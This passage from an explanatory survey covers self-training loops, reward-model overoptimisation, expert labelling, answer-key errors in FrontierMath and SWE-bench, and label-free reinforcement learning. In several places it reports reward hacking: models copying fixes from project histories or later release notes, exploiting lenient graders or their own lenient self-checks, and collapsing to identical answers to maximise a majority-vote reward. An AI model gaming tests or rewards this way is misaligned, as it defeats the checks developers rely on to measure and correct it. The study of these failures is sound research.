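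Yi and colleagues also prove that if a verifier rejects values that are too high but never any that are too low, the estimate eventually falls below every limit. An editor who rejected answers only for being too long could similarly push a model towards shorter and shorter ones, though answers can't shrink for ever.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

Real generative models don't have a single true parameter, so Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in experiments, whose code they published. They trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. Their quality filter was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round it scored the new images, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. This per-digit quota is a form of balancing that kept easy-to-draw digits from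 filling the training set.

The main measure was Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. After 40 filtered rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without filtering severely degraded quality. The filter that produced the best results was trained on all 60,000 real images, so it passed on information about many digits that the generator had not been trained on. Filters trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest filters, quality stalled early or declined.

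A second measure, based on how well the generator accounts for real test images, improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as the digits kept looking sharper. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). The filter favored realistic-looking digits but had no way to preserve unusual handwriting, so the outcome depended on which quality the researchers measured. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the main score, as the trade-off between variance and bias would suggest.

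The summarisation test used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised news articles, and the filter kept the one-eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while scores without the filter fluctuated around their starting point. This shows that filtered retraining can help with text, but the experiment can't test the prediction about biased verifiers, because the filter had access to the human summaries.

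### Selecting what people prefer

Yi's verifier checks whether an example is plausible, but many human curators choose a favourite instead. For example, the image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, which later models may train on.

Ferbach and colleagues model this by giving each output *x* a reward *r*(*x*) and assuming that people choose it with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*). If they choose from a large number of candidates and the next model matches their choices exactly, its probabilities become

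*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) *e*^*r*(*x*) / E[*e*^*r*],

where the bottom line is an average over the current model's output. Suppose a model draws cats and dogs equally often, and people are twice as likely to choose a given cat picture as a given dog picture. After one round the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of cats. After ten they are 1,024 to 1, although nobody's preference was stronger than 2 to 1. Choosing from fewer candidates slows the change without altering where it ends.

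The average of *e*^*r* rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement therefore depends on differences in reward between outputs, and over many rounds it eliminates them. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. If several kinds of output share that reward, they keep their original proportions, so some variety can survive, but outputs that people like even slightly less disappear.

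A standard method of training on human preferences penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. Again assuming many candidates, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as that method with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. The effective penalty therefore weakens with each round, without anyone deciding to weaken it, and after ten rounds it is a tenth of what it was after one.

In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier stood in for the human curator. When the reward favored airplanes, the generator collapsed to producing airplanes within ten rounds. Even when the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the proportions of the classes grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

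Mixing in real photographs kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward still rose for a time. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a mixture can drift. When people choose among four candidates, the guarantee applies only if selected synthetic images make up less than a quarter of the training data.

Yi's theorem can't show this loss of diversity because the model it analyses keeps the same spread of values in every round and learns only their centre. A biased judge of plausibility shifts that centre to the wrong place, whereas repeatedly selecting favourites narrows the model's output, even if people really hold the preference being applied.

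### Detecting when a loop has stopped learning

If gains stall or reverse, a developer needs to know when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on the data from that round. They then measure how poorly it predicts the next round's data, and subtract how poorly it predicts the data it trained on. If the small model fits perfectly, the result is

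*C*ₜ = KL(*p*ₜ‖*p*ₜ₋₁) + *H*(*p*ₜ) − *H*(*p*ₜ₋₁),

where *p*ₜ is the distribution of the data in round *t*. The measure is zero when two consecutive rounds have the same distribution. A contracting loop can also push it slightly below zero, because the entropy *H* falls.

Wang and colleagues ran a model with 4 billion weights through 15 rounds of self-training on mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15, while the average number of different correct solution methods per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. A separate warning measure reached zero in round 3. Across six self-training methods, this measure fell below its warning level, set at 10% of its initial value, one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

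Stopping after two consecutive low readings on the new measure gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% for running all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems with known answers no longer improved gave 47.01%. The new measure therefore gave most of the benefit of stopping early without needing known answers.

It also measures novelty rather than truth. A round full of new nonsense would score highly because the small model would predict it badly. In the worked example, the measure would fall towards zero as the model settled at 10.5. That would correctly show that the loop had stopped moving, but it would not show the error of 0.5.

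Once the measure stays low, Wang and colleagues add questions from open mathematics collections. They divide the model's recent work into correct and incorrect answers and train one small model on each group. They then select outside questions that resemble the incorrect group more than the correct one and differ from the previous round's data. Adding these questions raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 53.55 to 55.67. The model being trained still writes the solutions, and the most common answer among its attempts counts as correct, so this step adds new problems but no independent check on the model's answers.

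### A curator nobody re-examines

Yi's theorem applies to human experts and programs alike. If either judges by a fixed standard and nobody checks it against new evidence, the model will learn the errors in that standard along with what is correct in it. This happens sooner when the curator is more selective.

The verifier also needs to be retested as training continues, because Feng's threshold depends on how the verifier's mistakes relate to the generator's, and the generator changes in every round. Measuring φ and ψ again requires a fresh sample with known answers, including examples the verifier rejected. A reviewer who sees only accepted examples can find errors among them but can't tell how many good ones the verifier rejected.

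In the worked example, once the model has settled at 10.5, the verifier rejects 16% of its values as too low and 16% as too high, so the verifier looks well centred. If an auditor gives the same verifier real measurements, which are centred on 10 with the same spread, it rejects 31% as too low and only 7% as too high, which reveals its bias. An instrument could supply those measurements, so the audit needs evidence from outside the loop but not necessarily a human judge.

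Developers who add outside data to the training mixture still need to check the curator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a limited amount of real data failed to protect a generator from a curator who selected images maliciously.

No instrument can measure qualities such as beauty or tone, so the audit's evidence about them has to come from people, whose standards may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences change along with the model they use, and identifies preference drift as a risk alongside lost diversity. If people come to like what the model already produces, asking them again will show growing approval even if the output has moved away from what they originally wanted.

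## Why one batch of human labels is not enough

Human judgement is expensive, so developers often collect a single batch of comparisons and use the resulting reward model to score everything the language model writes from then on. The more training changes the language model, the less trustworthy those scores become.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model has to turn thousands of choices between two replies into a single number for each reply. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe as standard. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers *A* is

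P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if *A*'s reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The reward model is itself a language model with an added part that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the choices that raters made.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The labels record which of two replies was better, not whether either was good. They also cover only the replies that raters saw, which the language model wrote before it had trained on any of this feedback.

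### How labels go stale

Reinforcement learning then changes what the language model writes. As its replies become less like the ones in the comparisons, the reward model has to score kinds of text it was not trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was also the better one in every comparison. The reward model learns that longer is better, and a language model trained on its scores keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This happens even though the raters made no mistakes, because they never saw an answer that was too long.

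To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

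For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the curve gives these values.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
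| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Past 7.4 the model is worse than it was before training. The small reward model's score still keeps rising, roughly in proportion to *d*, so the training reward does not show the decline.

The formula can't be exact near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tested a similar formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the reward model picks one. They chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

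Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the final quality a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not raise the quality at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

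Doing without a reward model does not seem to avoid the problem. Some methods, including the direct preference optimization that failed in CARE, train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The old comparisons seem to be the source of the problem, whichever method a developer uses to learn from them.

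### A bigger batch or a newer one

One response is to collect a much larger batch at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show why this brings so little. In their model, true quality varies among replies along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any given reply suits a given prompt with probability *p*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

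σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and the labels hold no information about any others. At best, a model can choose the best labelled reply that suits the prompt. But the best of *n* draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the average, which grows extremely slowly with *n*. If the gain is proportional to √ln *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less divergence wastes some of the labels, while allowing more risks over-optimisation.

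A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best quality reached. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. The same pattern appeared when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

The proof assumes the developer picks every comparison without knowing anything about the quality of the replies. Its limit therefore applies to a single batch of labels, but not to a developer who trains the model for a while, looks at what it now writes, and asks for labels on that.

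Gao and colleagues had calculated how much such fresh labels might improve true quality. If the developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with new labels and a new reward model for each, true quality ends up *bd* ln *k* higher than with a single batch. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same and that the distances add up. In the example above, a single batch leaves quality at zero when *d* is 7.4. Four batches would bring it to 5.1 at the same distance, because each stage covers only 1.85 and stops before its peak. They expected the benefit to run out at some number of stages. They also thought that fresh labels would reduce only the errors on unfamiliar replies, which mostly determine *b*, and not the ordinary noise in the reward model's scores, which lowers *a*.

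Wolf and colleagues later ran four rounds of this procedure on a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest labels. That reward model had no more labels than the first-round model, so the improvement must have come from labelling replies that were more relevant. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better. However, the gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four, so the improvement was smaller than Gao's formula would suggest.

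Fresh labels also failed to fix a model that had already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded whatever the model had learned in previous rounds. It is therefore riskier for a self-improving pipeline to always build on its latest model than to restart from the original.

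In all of these experiments, a model stood in for the human raters. The results are good evidence that an outside judge has to keep seeing the model's current output, but they can't show that the judge must be a person. Gao and colleagues also mention that real raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, a problem these experiments leave out.

### What expert data work consists of

New labels are harder to get once few people can tell whether the model's answer is right. AI developers have turned to mathematicians, programmers and other specialists, often through companies such as Scale AI and Mercor.

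In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe, who trains language models for a living, describes how a friend, R, produced training data while studying mathematics and philosophy in Britain. R proposed a question with a single definite answer, and the model was given the answer and tried to write out reasoning that led to it. R then marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model tried again from there. A complete solution could take three or four corrections.

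These labels are up to date because each one corrects a mistake the current model has just made. They also contain more information than a comparison does, since the model learns where its reasoning failed and what should have come next.

The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of R's tasks were reviewing other people's questions for $25 an hour. If the model solved a question quickly, R earned nothing for it. The company closed his account without explaining why. This is one worker's experience, told by a friend, but the payment rule affects the data because a worker who is paid only when the model fails can earn money with a badly worded problem as well as a hard one. Reviewers earning half the advertised rate had to tell the two apart.

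Specialists also build environments, in which a model practises a whole job instead of answering a question. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use them. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. In one task, the model might have to produce a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a reference solution. Other graders run software tests or have an AI model mark the work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain.

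Interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Some of that money pays for adjusting the difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. If the model never succeeds, a second expert may try to solve the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. The builders also have to keep the model from cheating, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the same code. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

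These companies had less trouble finding experts than checking their work. One researcher asked how a company could be sure that its contractors were "not just using LLMs". If they are, the developer is paying for human checks that a language model did.

A grader can score any number of attempts, just as the rules of chess can decide any number of self-play games. Its author does most of the work before training starts and doesn't need to revise it each time the model changes, unless the model learns to exploit it. But a mistake in the grader can affect any attempt it scores.

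Spending on environments has grown quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Some of the most confident statements about the need for this work come from companies that profit from it. SuperAnnotate, which offers to help build environments, says that people who know the job must write both the tasks and the reward system. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a conversation with two people from the environment company Prime Intellect, calls environment construction "the new data labeling". Mechanize, another vendor, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay for better tasks because each will use about $2,400 of computing. That estimate assumes that the model's transcripts will soon be about half a million tokens long and that developers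 will reuse each task five times.

In circe's view, labelling is "work that eats itself", because models that have learned from experts can then produce similar data more cheaply. Current spending can't show whether this is right, because developers would spend heavily now whether they expected to need experts for decades or only until the models caught up.

### Errors in the answer keys

Experts also make mistakes, even when other experts check their work. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a collection so hard that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of these flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing a corrected version. That version came out in June,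 and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that the models' scores rose on the corrected problems while their ranking stayed much the same, so some answers that had been marked wrong must have been right. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* had earlier mentioned two faulty problems found during an evaluation of GPT-5.2, and several versions of the model deserved credit for at least one of them.

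SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, went through an unusually careful human check. Each problem gives the model a reported bug in an open-source project, and hidden tests decide whether the model has fixed it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three working independently on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

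The tests for one problem called a function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix with any other name failed. Another problem described one fault, but its tests covered three. Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them shows that it had learned the required setting from the project's later release notes.

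OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a judgement before they looked at the AI analysis, and identified 249 as broken.

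People and AI tools both contributed to these corrections, and neither was reliable alone. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the filter narrowed 731 tasks to 286, few enough for engineers to examine, and the engineers then found more faults than the agents had. But they reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. SWE-bench Verified also shows that three engineers can approve a problem that six others later reject.

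Looking for problems that a strong model repeatedly fails is an easy way to find suspicious ones, and OpenAI chose its 138 this way. The method is good at finding tests that are too strict but much worse at finding tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those. The SWE-bench Pro audit did not select tasks by failure alone, and its engineers and agents differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

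Even a sound test doesn't help if the model can get the answer without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### What a faulty key would teach

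FrontierMath and SWE-bench are meant for evaluation, but developers train on tasks of the same kind. A budget of $200 per training task leaves little money for five engineers to review each one, so errors may well be as common in training tasks as in these benchmarks.

Errors in an answer key are harmful when the model is apt to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Other errors would only waste computing power. Suppose the key to a maths problem is wrong and the model gives the right answer in seven of eight attempts. If the eighth attempt is wrong in a different way from the key, no answer matches, every reward is zero, and the model learns nothing. But if the eighth attempt contains the same mistake as the key, it earns a reward of 1 while the average is 0.125, so training makes the mistake more likely and the right answer less likely.

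The noise in Aouad's experiment was random, so mistakes in one comparison could cancel out mistakes in others. But a wrong key is wrong in the same direction every time a pipeline uses the task, which may be many times.

Tests that are too strict would reward a model for guessing or remembering details that nobody asked for, while tests that are too lenient would reward it for stopping before the work is finished. Lenient tests are probably the greater danger in training, because the usual quality checks don't catch them. When every attempt fails, a builder has a reason to ask another expert whether the task is possible, but a task with a one-third success rate looks well calibrated even if some of the successes are incomplete.

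Faulty tests also affect the decision about which model to release. A model that solved every sound problem in SWE-bench Verified and failed the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of OpenAI's audit. With so little room left for real improvement, a pipeline that promoted whichever version scored higher could easily promote the one trained on more of the answers.

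## Rewards without human labels

Answer keys are expensive and sometimes wrong, so many researchers have tried to train models without them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sort these methods by where the reward comes from in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) An intrinsic reward comes from the model itself, either from its confidence in an answer or from agreement among several of its answers. An external reward comes from outside the model, such as from a program that runs the model's code. A pipeline that uses only intrinsic rewards has no independent check, so it directly tests whether one is needed.

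### The majority vote as an answer key

The most common intrinsic reward is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, the most frequent final answer counts as correct, and every attempt that gave this answer gets a reward of 1. If a model gets a maths problem right in 40% of attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the vote usually picks the right answer, and training on the vote can raise accuracy on that problem towards 100%. But if the most frequent answer is wrong, the same training makes the model stop giving the right answer.

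He and colleagues work out how the probabilities change. Training of this kind maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model,

E[*r*] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the current model's distribution over answers, π is the new one, and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, multiply each probability in π₀ by *e*^(*r*/β) and divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1. Call this distribution π\*. The expression above is then equal to

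β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice. Because the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others, the majority answer's probability *p* becomes

*p* *e*^(1/β) / (*p* *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. An answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer rises just as fast as a right one.

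In practice, each round takes only a small step towards π\*. He et al. conclude that *p* still converges to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each step raises its probability. If every problem behaved this way, final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which the first vote was right. For example, a model whose first votes were right on 60% of problems would end at 60% accuracy, however long it trained. This is an approximation, because training on one problem also changes the answers to others.

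### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, using about 17,000 competition maths problems. They rewarded one copy for matching the true answers and another for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Early in training, the copy without labels matched the other on three sets of test problems and at times did better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They also varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

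In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already seen this pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two of their three training sets, majority voting matched the best accuracy achieved with true labels. On the third, which He and colleagues later used, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with labels eventually achieved, then dropped sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This behaviour earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

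Shafayat and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, but only with a strength of 0.001. In the formula above, that strength would multiply the odds of the majority answer by *e*^1000, so the penalty barely restrained the model.

The early gains are real, but they don't show that the votes were right. He and colleagues trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because its initial vote on them was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on other problems still improved. The model may have been learning something more general than the answers, such as how to present a final answer in the expected format. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that gains in training without labels can also come from spurious rewards or from test questions that the model has already seen. Results also depend on the model family. Majority voting failed by step 40 when He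 and colleagues applied it to the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

To see whether an intrinsic reward corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. On 22 problems, training increased the model's confidence in what was already its most likely answer. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

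Rewards for confidence can also fail in ways that voting doesn't. One method rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 90%, a 10-word answer scores 35% and a 100-word answer scores 0.003%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Other methods reward low average uncertainty per word. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model learned to repeat itself.

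Developers can keep the early gains by stopping training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the problems, about 170, and used their true answers only to measure the model's accuracy. They stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked, and accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best.

They also tried two methods without true answers. In one, the original model voted on every problem before training began, and those votes served as a fixed answer key. Gains were similar and training was much more stable, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the key, although the key still contained all of the original model's mistakes. The other method trained only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most. It prevented collapse for three passes through the data and brought accuracy to about the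 level reached by training on the full set with true answers. The researchers did not show that either method would work indefinitely.

### Why more problems can make collapse worse

He and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Each step used 32 problems, so the smallest run repeated every problem 600 times and the largest used most of its problems about once.

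Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on a small set of problems, its attempts at each problem soon all agree, so every attempt earns the same reward and learning stops. This explains why small sets are safe, but not why training on a large set would push the model towards a single answer for unrelated problems. Ding (2026) offers an explanation based on what the problems share in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*.

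In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, which can be called yes and no. The model's leaning on a problem has one part specific to that problem and one part common to all of them, such as a general habit of saying yes. If *p* is the probability of yes and three attempts vote, the average push towards yes is proportional to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Suppose the model says yes 60% of the time on half of the problems and 40% of the time on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out and the model's shared tendency to say yes doesn't change. If chance raises both rates by two points, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. This moves the shared tendency further towards yes and makes the next imbalance larger.

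The effect reverses when the model is nearly certain. If the probabilities rise from 90% and 10% to 91% and 11%, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.076, and the habit moves back. The reversal happens at probabilities of about 79% and 21%. Between those values, a small shared bias reinforces itself.

The number of problems matters because each problem's own part learns mainly when training reaches that problem, so answers take longer to settle in a larger set. The common habit learns from every problem in every step, which gives it more time to grow before they do. In one of Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at about 536 problems. This happens to be close to the range that He and colleagues found, but Ding chose the strength of the common habit and did not measure it in a language model.

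In Ding's theory, no training set is large enough to cause collapse if learning on one problem makes the model sufficiently more confident in its existing answers to the others. In the simplest version of the theory, a model that starts out confident on every problem also avoids collapse. In both cases, the model may keep wrong answers.

Ding tested the theory on a small network that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. When Ding redesigned the network so that it couldn't shift all its answers in the same direction, no run collapsed. Runs collapsed again when Ding added a shift shared by all answers. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but predictions made before training were right in only 71% of cases and underestimated how often runs would collapse. Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often. The network did so, but its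 accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Rewarding rare answers

A developer can also encourage exploration by adding a bonus for unusual answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large the bonus must be. It adds *c* ln(*G*/*n*) to the reward for each attempt, where *G* is the number of attempts, *n* is how many of them gave the same answer, and *c* is a constant the developer chooses.

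Suppose seven of eight attempts agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority, plus a bonus of 0.13*c*. The eighth earns only a bonus of 2.08*c*. The rare answer earns more in total if *c* is greater than about 0.51, or 1/ln(*G* − 1) when one of *G* attempts disagrees with the rest. Below that value, training continues to remove the rare answer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales the rewards in each group by how much they vary. A bonus added after this step has to be two to three times as large as one added before it, so a bonus size that works in one training program can fail in another that adds the bonus at a different point.

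Hwang and Hwang tried this on 128 maths problems, half of which they had chosen because the starting model's most common answer was wrong. Without a bonus, the model settled on a single answer for 66% to 79% of the problems that started out undecided. With *c* = 0.6, the share was at most 2%.

| | Before training | Voting alone | Voting with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
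| At least one right answer in 32 attempts | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when another model picks from 32 attempts | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

With the bonus, the model could still find more of the right answers over several attempts, but it lost almost all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. In the last row, a separate model trained to score reasoning chooses among the attempts. The untrained model did best on this measure, so both kinds of training made results worse for a developer who already had such a scoring model.

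Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus of this kind can't correct a wrong majority on a single problem. The bonus treats all answers alike, so whichever answer was more probable at the start remains more probable. To make the right answer more probable than a popular wrong one, training needs some information about which answer is right.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Recognising a right answer can be much easier than producing one. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap. For example, it takes some searching to make 96 from the numbers 2, 5, 7 and 9, using each once, but anyone can check that 7 × (5 + 9) − 2 equals 96. Finding a formula for an integral may also be hard, but a computer can quickly test a proposed formula numerically.

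If the gap is large, a model may even be able to judge its own work. He and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 number puzzles of this kind. After each attempt, they separately prompted the model to check whether its answer reached the target, and used its verdict as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising, and both models did much better than when they were rewarded for confidence.

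He and colleagues count this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a puzzle answer is correct. However, the model being trained still judged the answers, so the check was not independent in the sense used here. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that every pipeline needs an independent check. But checking an answer in this task takes only a few sums, and even so, the smaller base model succeeded with one wording of the checking instruction and failed with another. A model that can't reliably recognise a right answer would gain less from judging itself.

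### Programs, proofs and games

Rewards can come from a checker that the model can't influence. For code, a separate program runs the model's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The comparison takes little time, so it can supply rewards for millions of attempts.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. How the proof was found makes no difference. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as He and colleagues describe it, trained on millions of problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. If a translation changes the meaning of a problem, a valid proof still establishes a theorem, though not the one the mathematician intended. Such errors are therefore less harmful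 for learning to write proofs than for answering a particular question.

Self-play in games, where the rules determine the winner, has provided this kind of reward for much longer. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. It searched possible future moves to find better choices than the network could make alone, then trained the network on those choices and on the final results of the games.

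He and colleagues argue that these rewards are more promising in the long run because the checker doesn't get worse as the model gets better. That is true of what the checker measures, such as whether a program passes a given set of tests. But if the tests leave something out, a more capable model may be better at exploiting the omission.

Existing text can also serve as a check. In some methods that He and colleagues survey, the model reasons about how a real document continues and earns a reward if it predicts the next words correctly. Nobody has to label anything, and the model can't change what the author wrote. But the model is rewarded for matching the author even where the author made a mistake.

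### When the model also sets the tasks

AlphaZero played a fixed set of games, whereas *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that also writes its own exercises. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a separate program runs them to check that the code works, is safe and gives the same output every time. If it passes, the output becomes the answer key.

The system uses three kinds of exercise: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits several examples. The model trains on both proposing and solving them. He and colleagues note that the method requires no human-written problems or solutions.

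Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied which mistakes a loop of this kind can correct. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote up to 3,000 exercises and attempted each one eight times. It then trained on its correct solutions to the exercises it solved at least once but not every time.

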